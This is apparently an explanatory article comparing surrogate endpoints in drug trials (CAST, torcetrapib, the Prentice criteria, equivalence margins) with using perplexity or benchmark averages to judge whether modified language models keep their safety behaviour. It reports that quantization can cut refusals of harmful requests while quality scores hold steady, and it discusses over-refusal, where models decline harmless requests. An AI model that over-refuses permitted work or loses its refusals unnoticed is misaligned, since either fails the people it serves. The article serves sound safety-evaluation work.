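# When capability scores fail to predict safety behavior in modified AI models

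## What it means for a capability score to stand in for safety

Developers often modify a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, before it reaches users. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, train it further on their own material, or blend it with another model. They then check that it still works, usually with a capability score, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text or answers exam questions. Tests of safety behavior, such as whether the model still refuses to help someone commit a crime, cost more, and developers often run them later or not at all.

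Suppose a team's chat model has passed its safety tests, and an engineer makes a copy that stores each of the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory it needs to roughly a quarter. The copy predicts a standard sample of text almost as well as the original, with perplexity (the usual measure, where lower is better) rising from 6.0 to 6.1. If the team decides on this basis not to rerun the refusal tests, it is treating perplexity, a capability score, as evidence about refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that developers often screen compressed models this way. Among the paper's 51 combinations of model and storage format, some kept their quality scores but refused far fewer harmful requests.

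### Surrogates and true outcomes

Drug trials face a similar choice. The outcome that matters to a patient, such as living longer or avoiding a stroke, may take years and thousands of participants to observe, so investigators measure something quicker, called the *surrogate*. The *true outcome* is whatever the decision is about. The US FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a surrogate endpoint as something a trial measures instead of directly observing how well patients feel or function, or how long they live. It adds that scientific evidence should support the expectation that the surrogate predicts benefit or harm.

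*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists some typical surrogates and the outcomes they stand in for: blood pressure for stroke and heart failure, tumour response for overall survival, and body mass index for diabetes and heart disease. It cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials, depending on the field and the definition, use a surrogate as their main outcome. Using a surrogate saves time and money, but it can be badly misleading. In the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

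The vocabulary also applies to language models if we treat the modification as the drug. Schultzberg (2026) makes this comparison for AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treating each change to a system as one trial. Schultzberg's true outcome is commercial, such as whether a support agent resolves a customer's problem, but the same setup works for safety.

| Role | Drug trial | Modified language model |
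|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A blood-pressure drug | A modification, such as 4-bit storage |
| Comparison | Patients on placebo | The unmodified model |
| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Capability score |
| True outcome | Stroke | Safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests |
| Surrogate effect | Change in blood pressure | Change in the capability score |
| True effect | Change in the number of strokes | Change in safety behavior |

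The team's decision depends on how a change in the score relates to a change in refusals. More capable models may also tend to behave better, but that would not settle whether a modification that leaves the score unchanged also leaves refusals unchanged. Schultzberg makes the same distinction for products, where a benchmark can rank different models just as people would and still fail to predict the effect of a particular change.

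In the drug trial, each patient has both a blood pressure reading and a later medical history, so investigators can relate the two within one person. A team testing a modified model can't relate its two measurements this way, because it measures perplexity on encyclopedia articles and refusals on harmful requests, and no single item has both.

### Kinds of modification

*Quantization* rounds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that each takes fewer bits to store. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) describe the simplest rounding rule in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. The largest value in a group sets a step size, and every value moves to the nearest multiple of that step. They apply the rule to the values that pass through a model as it runs, but it works the same way on weights. With four bits, the rule allows 15 levels, from −7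 to 7. If the largest value is 0.70, the step is 0.10, so 0.34 becomes 0.30 and 0.04 becomes zero.

*Pruning* removes weights or whole parts of the network that are judged to contribute little. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, so it produces a new model rather than an edited copy. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples to teach the model a task or style. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture, most simply by averaging them. Compression methods such as pruning and distillation aim to preserve the model's behavior, while fine-tuning and merging aim to change some of it, and the developer hopes the rest stays the same.

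### Capability scores

Perplexity is the cheapest check on any of these. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a reference text of *N* tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

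Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better. Suppose a quantized copy gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16. Its perplexity is also 4, although the last token has become half as likely.

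*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, notes that developers like perplexity as a quick check after compression because it needs no labelled answers. It is less clear how much a small change in perplexity should reassure them, even about capabilities. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared quantization settings on four models and found that perplexity correctly ordered 33 of 34 pairs by how much factual question-answering accuracy they lost. It was a poorer guide to the size of the loss. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, perplexity gave the right order for classification but not for numerical questions.

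A *benchmark average* is the mean of a model's scores on several benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Each score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Common benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of benchmarks that a developer can run from a single software package. If a model scores 70, 60 and 80 on three benchmarks, its average is 70. A modified copy that scores 76, 62 and 72 also averages 70, so the average doesn't show the eight-point loss on the third benchmark.

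Losses and gains also cancel within a single benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two 4-bit copies of one model, made by different methods, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The copies' scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong from the first copy to the second, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

Perplexity and benchmark averages are *aggregate capability metrics*, meaning each is a single number averaged over many tokens or tasks. Few if any of those tokens or tasks involve a request the model should refuse.

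### Refusals and the judge model

A team measures a model's *refusal rate* by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and computing the share it declines. The estimate is often imprecise. For a model that refuses all 100 requests, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100%, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the data.

Measuring refusals also requires deciding what counts as one. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so teams usually use a *judge model*, a second language model that labels each reply as refusing or complying. The results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to record no refusal when a reply answers only part of the request, answers after a warning, or is garbled and does not clearly refuse. Under that rule,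 a badly compressed model that has begun to produce nonsense gets a lower refusal rate without having become more dangerous.

Judge models' labels match human labels fairly well. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie et al. (2025) collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that small judge models fine-tuned for the job were about as accurate as judges the size of GPT-4. When Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 items, its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them. In a before-and-after comparison, the judge's average error matters less than whether that error is the same for both versions. Schultzberg shows that a judge with equal accuracy on the old and new versions only rescales the measured change, but a judge whose accuracy differs between them can reverse its sign. A modification that alters how a model phrases its replies could plausibly cause such a difference in accuracy.

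Safety scores also vary by chance. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of models that run with fewer of their internal sub-networks active, uses a judge to label replies to 472 harmful requests as safe or harmful. When the study reran the unmodified models four times with the requests in shuffled order, the share of harmful replies moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points, because graphics processors that handle requests in batches do not reproduce their results exactly. A two-point drop after quantization may therefore be noise.

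### Why more refusal is not more safety

*Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests. Testers measure it with safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A team that reports only refusals of harmful requests cannot tell good judgment from indiscriminate caution. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* points out that a model that refuses everything earns a perfect score on that measure.

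A model that readily refuses requests may still give harmful help. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used judge models to sort replies from 21 models into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%. Across all 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance, so the harmful-compliance rates, which matter more for safety, are less reliable.

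The earlier OR-Bench study, which used a larger set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, found that models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878 across 25 models. This seems to conflict with the later finding, but the two are compatible, even apart from the difference in models. The harm a model does depends on what it writes when it doesn't refuse. Some replies that contain no refusal are useless to a would-be criminal, and others answer only the permissible part of a request.

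A refusal rate measures only part of *harmlessness*, the property that a model's outputs do not cause or assist harm. A list of single harmful requests doesn't test for other harmful conduct, such as leaking private data or giving in over a long conversation. If a modification raises the refusal rate, the team still has to find out which requests the model newly refuses.

### Showing the absence of a loss

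The analogy with medicine has an important limit, because a drug company normally uses a surrogate to show a benefit. If a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, it should also reduce strokes. The team with the 4-bit copy wants to show that the copy has lost nothing, so it infers from unchanged perplexity that refusals are unchanged too. That is a claim of equivalence, which statisticians handle differently from a claim of difference.

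Failing to find a significant difference between two versions of a model does not show that they are the same, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between any two models. For years, medical researchers mistook this kind of result for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a test that had only failed to find a difference.

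A sound claim needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest acceptable difference, which the investigators must set before they see the results. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out the rules in terms of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two treatments. Showing that a new treatment is better requires the whole interval to lie above zero. Equivalence within a margin Δ requires it to lie between −Δ and +Δ. *Non-inferiority*, meaning that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse, requires only that it lie above −Δ.

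Suppose the team will tolerate a three-point drop in the refusal rate. The 4-bit copy's refusal rate is one point lower than the original's, with a confidence interval from −4 to +2. An ordinary test shows no significant difference, because the interval includes zero. The copy fails the non-inferiority test, however, because a four-point drop remains possible. With more prompts, the interval might narrow to −2.5 to +0.5, and the copy would pass.

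For safety, the question is usually one-sided, because refusals of harmful requests must not fall too far and over-refusal must not rise too far. Guidance from drug regulators only partly covers how to set such margins. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explicitly gives no advice on comparing the safety of drugs. The European draft covers these comparisons and recommends basing the margin on a clinical judgment of how much added risk is acceptable.

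A team that uses a capability score to judge safety also needs evidence linking the two. It can decide in advance that perplexity may rise by at most 2%, but that limit protects refusals only if there is evidence that perplexity changes of that size go with acceptable changes in refusal. Without that evidence, the team has shown only that the modified copy predicts encyclopedia articles about as well as the original.

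An insensitive measurement makes a drug less likely to pass a trial that looks for a benefit but more likely to pass one that looks for equivalence, because it can miss real differences between the two arms. Regulators call the ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*, and the European Medicines Agency warns that doubts about it can make an equivalence result uninterpretable. Investigators can check it directly by including a placebo arm. The counterpart for a language model would be a copy whose refusals have been deliberately removed. If that copy's perplexity also barely changes, steady perplexity is not evidence that a modified model still refuses.

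Developers of compressed models rarely state a margin even for capabilities. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and not one had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items *n* that such a claim requires, given the margin *m* and the share *p* of items on which the two versions disagree:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

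The constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose loss equals the margin, and give each one-sided test an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal. On MMLU, where compression typically changes the correctness of 14% of answers, a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a one-point margin requires 8,656.

Refusal tests are often much smaller. If a modification changed the label on a tenth of the prompts, the smallest margin a test could support would be about eight points with 100 prompts and about 3.6 points with 472. Under the European draft, sponsors should acknowledge when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, rather than pick a wider margin that the trial can meet.

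## Drugs that improved a surrogate and harmed patients, 1989 to 2007

### Extra heartbeats and the CAST trial

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the heart drugs encainide and flecainide increased deaths among heart attack survivors. After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats that start in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers. Survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, usually from a much faster ventricular rhythm, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Both drugs suppressed them well by blocking the heart's sodium channels, which slows its electrical signals, but before the trial nobody knew whether patients who took them lived longer.

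CAST began in 1987. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry rules. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, they also needed a heart weak enough to pump out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint, so most participants had few symptoms or none.

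Before randomization, each patient tried the study drugs openly to see whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989. A drug worked in 1,727 of them (75%), and only those patients were randomly assigned to active treatment or placebo. Because the surrogate had already improved in every patient the trial compared, weak suppression can't explain the harm that followed.

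In April 1989, after a mean follow-up of ten months, the investigators stopped both drugs. The well-known risk ratios come from the first report. NEJM Journal Watch lists the final death counts, which cover slightly more patients and give almost the same ratio.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
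| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

Doctors treating such patients one at a time would probably have missed the harm. Some heart attack survivors die suddenly whatever they take, so a death in someone whose extra beats had disappeared would look as if the disease had caused it. Only comparison with a placebo group showed that most of the deaths among treated patients would not otherwise have happened in those ten months.

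Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a likely mechanism. Normally an electrical impulse crosses the heart muscle once and dies out, because the tissue behind it needs time to recover. If a drug slows the impulse, that tissue may recover soon enough to fire again, and the impulse can then circle indefinitely. So the slowing that removed isolated extra beats could also make a fatal rhythm easier to sustain. This mechanism can't explain all the deaths, since cardiac deaths that did not involve arrhythmia also rose, from 5 on placebo to 17 on the drugs.

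Other drugs had similar results. CAST also tested a third drug, moricizine, and the investigators ended that trial early too, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Lane and Tinker also describe SWORD, a trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a potassium channel instead. In that trial, 5.0% of patients taking d-sotalol died, against 3.1% on placebo.

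Researchers still disagree about how far CAST's result extends. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept the finding but argue that doctors have wrongly applied it to almost every kind of damaged heart. More than three quarters of CAST's patients entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. In one large matched comparison cited in the review, patients with stable coronary disease died less often on flecainide than on other rhythm drugs. However, doctors chose who received which drug, so the flecainide patients may have been healthier to begin with. In another large cohort, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class. If Karakasis and colleagues are right, a drug can suppress the same extra beats in two groups of patients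 but kill patients in only one of them.

### Torcetrapib and the cholesterol drugs that followed

Torcetrapib improved two surrogates by raising HDL, often called good cholesterol, and lowering LDL, the bad kind. It does this by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including LDL. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, and lowering LDL with statins was already known to prevent them.

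*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 people already taking a statin received torcetrapib or placebo. Most had cardiovascular disease and the rest had diabetes. After a year on the drug, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent than on placebo (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.44), and the risk of death was 58% higher (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). The trial's planners had expected an average follow-up of 4.5 years. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the trial ended in December 2006 after a median of 550 days.

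One explanation was that torcetrapib harmed patients through effects unrelated to cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't be what raises it. It is less clear whether the higher blood pressure caused the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it weakens the blood pressure explanation without ruling it out, and aldosterone also remains a possible cause.

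Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, objects that torcetrapib's side effects would have had to do an implausible amount of damage. They would have had to cancel the expected benefit of lower LDL and the much larger expected benefit of higher HDL, and then increase cardiovascular events by 25% (Sviridov mistakenly calls this an increase in mortality). The objection is strong if raising HDL protects the heart, but if raising HDL does nothing, a much smaller side effect could account for the harm. Rader, in an editorial on the trial, mentions imaging studies in which torcetrapib had no effect on the progression of arterial disease, which suggests that there was little benefit to cancel.

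Later drugs in the class offered a better test because they lacked most of torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. Large outcome trials tested dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012), evacetrapib (ACCELERATE, 2017) and anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017).

| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more events |
| Dalcetrapib | +31% to +40% | Minimal | No benefit |
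| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | No benefit |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer major coronary events |

The CETP inhibitor that raised HDL most did not help patients. Anacetrapib helped a little over about four years, and the REVEAL investigators judged the benefit to be about what the fall in non-HDL cholesterol would predict. These results show that HDL is a very poor guide to how a CETP inhibitor will affect patients, though they don't prove that side effects caused the deaths on torcetrapib.

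Supporters of CETP inhibitors now base their case on lowering LDL. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reported a cardiologist's argument that the drugs could help high-risk patients who miss their LDL targets on existing treatment. In September 2026 the European Commission approved a newer CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, for high cholesterol. The maker must still supply the final results of PREVAIL, its outcome trial, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's securities filing, *European Commission approves obicetrapib* (2026).

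### Fluoride and the quality of bone

Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis failed for a different reason, because the drug changed how bone density related to bone strength. Dense bones break less often, and fluoride makes bone denser. In *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, Riggs and colleagues (1990) gave fluoride or placebo to 202 women for four years. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but it did not reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group. Density also fell by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which a scan of the spine alone would have missed. Doctors had learned how density relates to strength from bone that grew without fluoride, and the bone that fluoride added seems to have been weaker than ordinary bone of the same density.

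### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, sorts such failures into four causal diagrams, with arrows connecting the disease, the surrogate, the true outcome and the treatment. In the ideal case, the disease and the treatment both affect the true outcome only through the surrogate. Each of the four diagrams shows a departure from this case.

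A disease may cause both the surrogate and the true outcome, without the surrogate affecting the outcome. The two are then correlated in patients, but changing the surrogate does not affect the disease. HDL may be an example. Sviridov suggests that a high HDL level can indicate that the body is clearing cholesterol from its tissues quickly. A CETP inhibitor raises the level by blocking one route by which cholesterol leaves HDL, without speeding up that clearance. Genetic evidence is consistent with this, since people who inherit a variant that raises their HDL do not have fewer heart attacks.

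In another diagram, the surrogate lies on a causal path to the outcome, but the disease also reaches that outcome by paths the treatment doesn't affect. Patients then benefit less than the change in the surrogate implies. A recent trial of pelacarsen may be an example. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle that genetic studies link to heart disease. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), pelacarsen cut Lp(a) by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 patients, with no change in cardiovascular events. Kausik Ray, a lipid researcher, still considers Lp(a) a cause of disease. He suggested in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering it might help only patients whose other risk factors are uncontrolled, or might take longer to work. The result would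 also be expected if Lp(a) were only a marker. Livingston (2026), in *8 Cardiology Headlines You Missed in November 2026*, reported that the ZEUS trial, which lowered the inflammatory signal IL-6 and was presented at the same meeting, also failed.

A treatment can also change the true outcome through a mechanism that barely affects the surrogate. In a 1991 trial, interferon gamma cut serious infections by about 70% in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells fail to kill bacteria. Yet the usual laboratory measure of those cells' bacteria-killing chemistry hardly changed, so a trial that measured only the surrogate would have missed the benefit. Of the four diagrams, this is the most worrying for a team that treats steady perplexity as reassurance, because a modification could reduce refusals without affecting perplexity.

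The last diagram adds an arrow from the treatment to the true outcome that bypasses the disease process. CAST fits this diagram best, since the drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended but killed patients by other means. Torcetrapib also fits if aldosterone or blood pressure did the damage. A harmful effect of this kind can outweigh a real benefit and produce what statisticians later called the surrogate paradox. More research on the surrogate won't reveal the effect, because it comes from the particular drug. The statin trials had given LDL a good record as a surrogate before ILLUMINATE began, but deaths rose among patients on torcetrapib even though their LDL fell by a quarter.

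The diagrams are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Almost two decades after ILLUMINATE, the first and last diagrams are both still plausible explanations for torcetrapib's failure, and both may be correct.

### Why blood pressure works

Blood pressure is an example of a trustworthy surrogate. Ettehad and colleagues (2016), in *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death*, pooled 123 trials with 613,815 participants and found that strokes fell by 27% for every 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure. A drug's effect on blood pressure is therefore some guide to both the direction and the size of its benefit.

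Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke partly because high pressure damages the walls of arteries and can burst them in the brain. But a close physical link is not enough, since the extra heartbeats in CAST also seemed closely linked to sudden death. Stronger evidence comes from comparing drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways. Diuretics make the kidneys shed salt and water, beta-blockers slow the heart, and calcium channel blockers relax the arteries. Each class has its own side effects. *Use of blood pressure lowering drugs in the prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Law, Morris and Wald, 2009) found that the main classes prevented strokes to a similar degree for a given fall in pressure, with calcium channel blockers slightly ahead. The reductions were also close to what long-term studies of untreated people had predicted. So many unrelated side effects are unlikely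 to prevent strokes by such similar amounts, so the protection probably comes from the fall in pressure.

Ray makes the same argument for LDL, which drugs have now lowered through five different pathways with benefit to patients. HDL never had such a record. Based on the LDL record, Ray expects enlicitide to cut cardiovascular risk by about 22% for each 38 mg/dL by which it lowers LDL. US regulators approved the pill in July 2026, before any outcome trial had reported. The argument is a good reason to expect the next drug to benefit patients, but that drug may also cause a harm of its own, as torcetrapib did.

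Even blood pressure is a better surrogate for some outcomes than for others. In ALLHAT, a large American trial of treatments for high blood pressure, patients on doxazosin had systolic pressures only 2 to 3 mm Hg higher than patients on a diuretic, but they developed heart failure twice as often. The investigators stopped the doxazosin arm in 2000.

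## Criteria for a valid surrogate within one trial, 1989 to 2013

### The Prentice criteria

In April 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He reserved the word for a measurement that correctly shows whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. Under this definition, a treatment must change the surrogate if and only if it changes the true outcome.

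Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put this definition into symbols. Let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. Let *f* stand for a probability distribution, and read the vertical bar as "given":

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

The left side means that the surrogate has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, and the right side means that the true outcome does. Both sides refer to a particular treatment, so a measurement can be a valid surrogate for one drug and not for another. For example, LDL cholesterol worked as a surrogate for statins but not for torcetrapib.

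Testing the definition directly would mean running many trials to see whether the surrogate and the true outcome always agreed. Prentice therefore proposed criteria that investigators can check in a single trial measuring both.

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| *f*(*T* \| *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*) | The treatment affects the true outcome |
| *f*(*S* \| *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*) | The treatment affects the surrogate |
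| *f*(*T* \| *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*) | The surrogate predicts the true outcome |
| *f*(*T* \| *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* \| *S*) | Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on treatment |

The last condition is the central one, and statisticians often call it the Prentice criterion. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Treated patients with a systolic pressure of 140 should then have strokes as often as untreated patients at the same pressure. If they have more strokes, the drug may also be affecting stroke risk in a way that blood pressure doesn't measure.

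It is much easier to show that a surrogate predicts the outcome than to show that it meets the Prentice criterion. In AIDS patients, for example, falling counts of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, reliably accompanied shorter survival. But Buyse and Molenberghs recount that researchers found CD4 counts to be of limited value for judging whether a drug helped.

The Prentice criterion matters because of how the outcomes in each group of patients add up. The overall distribution of outcomes in a group is an average of the distributions at each surrogate value, weighted by how common each value is:

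$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

If the Prentice criterion holds, *Z* drops out of the first term inside the integral. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, *Z* drops out of the second term. The right-hand side then does not depend on the treatment, so the treatment cannot have changed the true outcome.

The team with the 4-bit copy wants to make this inference. But the argument requires the whole distribution of the surrogate to stay the same, and an unchanged average doesn't guarantee that. The team also can't check the Prentice criterion with its usual tests, which share no items.

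The inference in the other direction is weaker. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, showed that the criterion alone doesn't allow investigators to infer an effect on the true outcome from an effect on the surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial example with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate that has three levels:

| Surrogate level | Risk of the outcome at this level | Share of untreated patients | Share of treated patients |
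|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The risk at each level is the same with or without treatment, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly. The treatment changes the surrogate by moving everyone from the middle level to the other two, but the overall risk is 56% in both groups because the gains and losses cancel. This can't happen with a surrogate that has only two levels, and Prentice's criteria are then equivalent to the definition.

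### Why a non-significant test is not enough

To check the Prentice criterion, investigators usually fit a statistical model that predicts the true outcome from both the treatment and the surrogate, then test whether the treatment still has an effect. If the effect remains significant, the surrogate fails the criterion. If it does not, they may conclude too readily that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does.

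Buyse and Molenberghs show the flaw in this conclusion with a trial of interferon-α for macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart after one year. They asked whether losing at least two lines after six months could serve as a surrogate.

| | Placebo | Interferon-α |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two or more lines by six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
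| Lost three or more lines by one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| One-year loss among patients without the early loss | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| One-year loss among patients with the early loss | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

Interferon significantly worsened patients' sight on both the early (surrogate) and later measurements, and early loss strongly predicted later loss. The test of the Prentice criterion was not significant (*P* = 0.34), so by the usual reading the surrogate met all the criteria.

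However, the best estimate was that interferon still raised the odds of one-year loss by 44% among patients with the same six-month result. The trial was too small to distinguish that increase from zero. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the test statistic would have been 9.3 instead of 0.93, above the usual threshold of 3.84, and the surrogate would have failed.

Researchers are therefore more likely to accept a bad surrogate after a small trial than after a large one, just as they are more likely to claim equivalence by mistake. In 1992, the statistician Laurence Freedman and two colleagues pointed out that researchers can use the Prentice criterion to reject a poor surrogate but not to confirm a good one.

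### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the total effect of the treatment on the true outcome, and let β<sub>S</sub> be the adjusted effect, which is what remains when investigators compare patients with the same surrogate value. The *proportion explained* is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

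Suppose a drug improves patients' scores on a walking test by 10 points overall, but by only 4 points among patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. If the effect among patients with the same surrogate value were zero, the proportion would be 1, as the Prentice criterion requires. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion exceeded a high value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

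Despite its name, the measure isn't a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 1. If the adjusted effect were −2, the result would be 1.2. The surrogate would account for a benefit of 12 points, but harm that it doesn't capture would reduce the benefit to 10. If the adjusted effect were 13, the result would be −0.3. The surrogate would then suggest that the treatment does harm, although the treatment helps patients by some other means.

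The proportion is also hard to estimate in practice because its denominator is the total effect, which trials rarely measure precisely. Suppose the total effect of 10 has a standard error of 5, which makes it just significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 19.8. Even if the adjusted effect were known to be exactly 4, total effects in that range would give proportions from about −19 to 0.8. Freedman's group estimated that the total effect must exceed four standard errors for a reasonably accurate result. If the standard error were 2.5, a quarter of the total effect, the proportion would still range from about 0.2 to 0.7.

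In the macular degeneration trial, the proportion explained was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs also tried a continuous version, using the number of letters patients could read at six months as a surrogate for the number at one year. The proportion was 0.65, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.51. Both intervals are too wide to show much about whether the surrogate is good. When a trial has measured the effect on the true outcome precisely enough to show this, investigators have less need of a surrogate for that treatment.

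Buyse and Molenberghs recommended reporting two other numbers instead. The *adjusted association* measures how closely the surrogate and the true outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. It captures *individual-level surrogacy*, or how informative the surrogate is about each patient's outcome. The *relative effect* is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. Investigators need it to predict the effect on the true outcome from the effect on the surrogate.

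The trial gave strong evidence that the surrogate, early vision loss, predicts which patients will lose their sight. In the adjusted association, patients with early loss had 18.5 times the odds of later loss, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. Its evidence about how well the surrogate predicts a drug's effect was weak. The relative effect was 0.94, which suggests that interferon affected both measurements about equally, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15.

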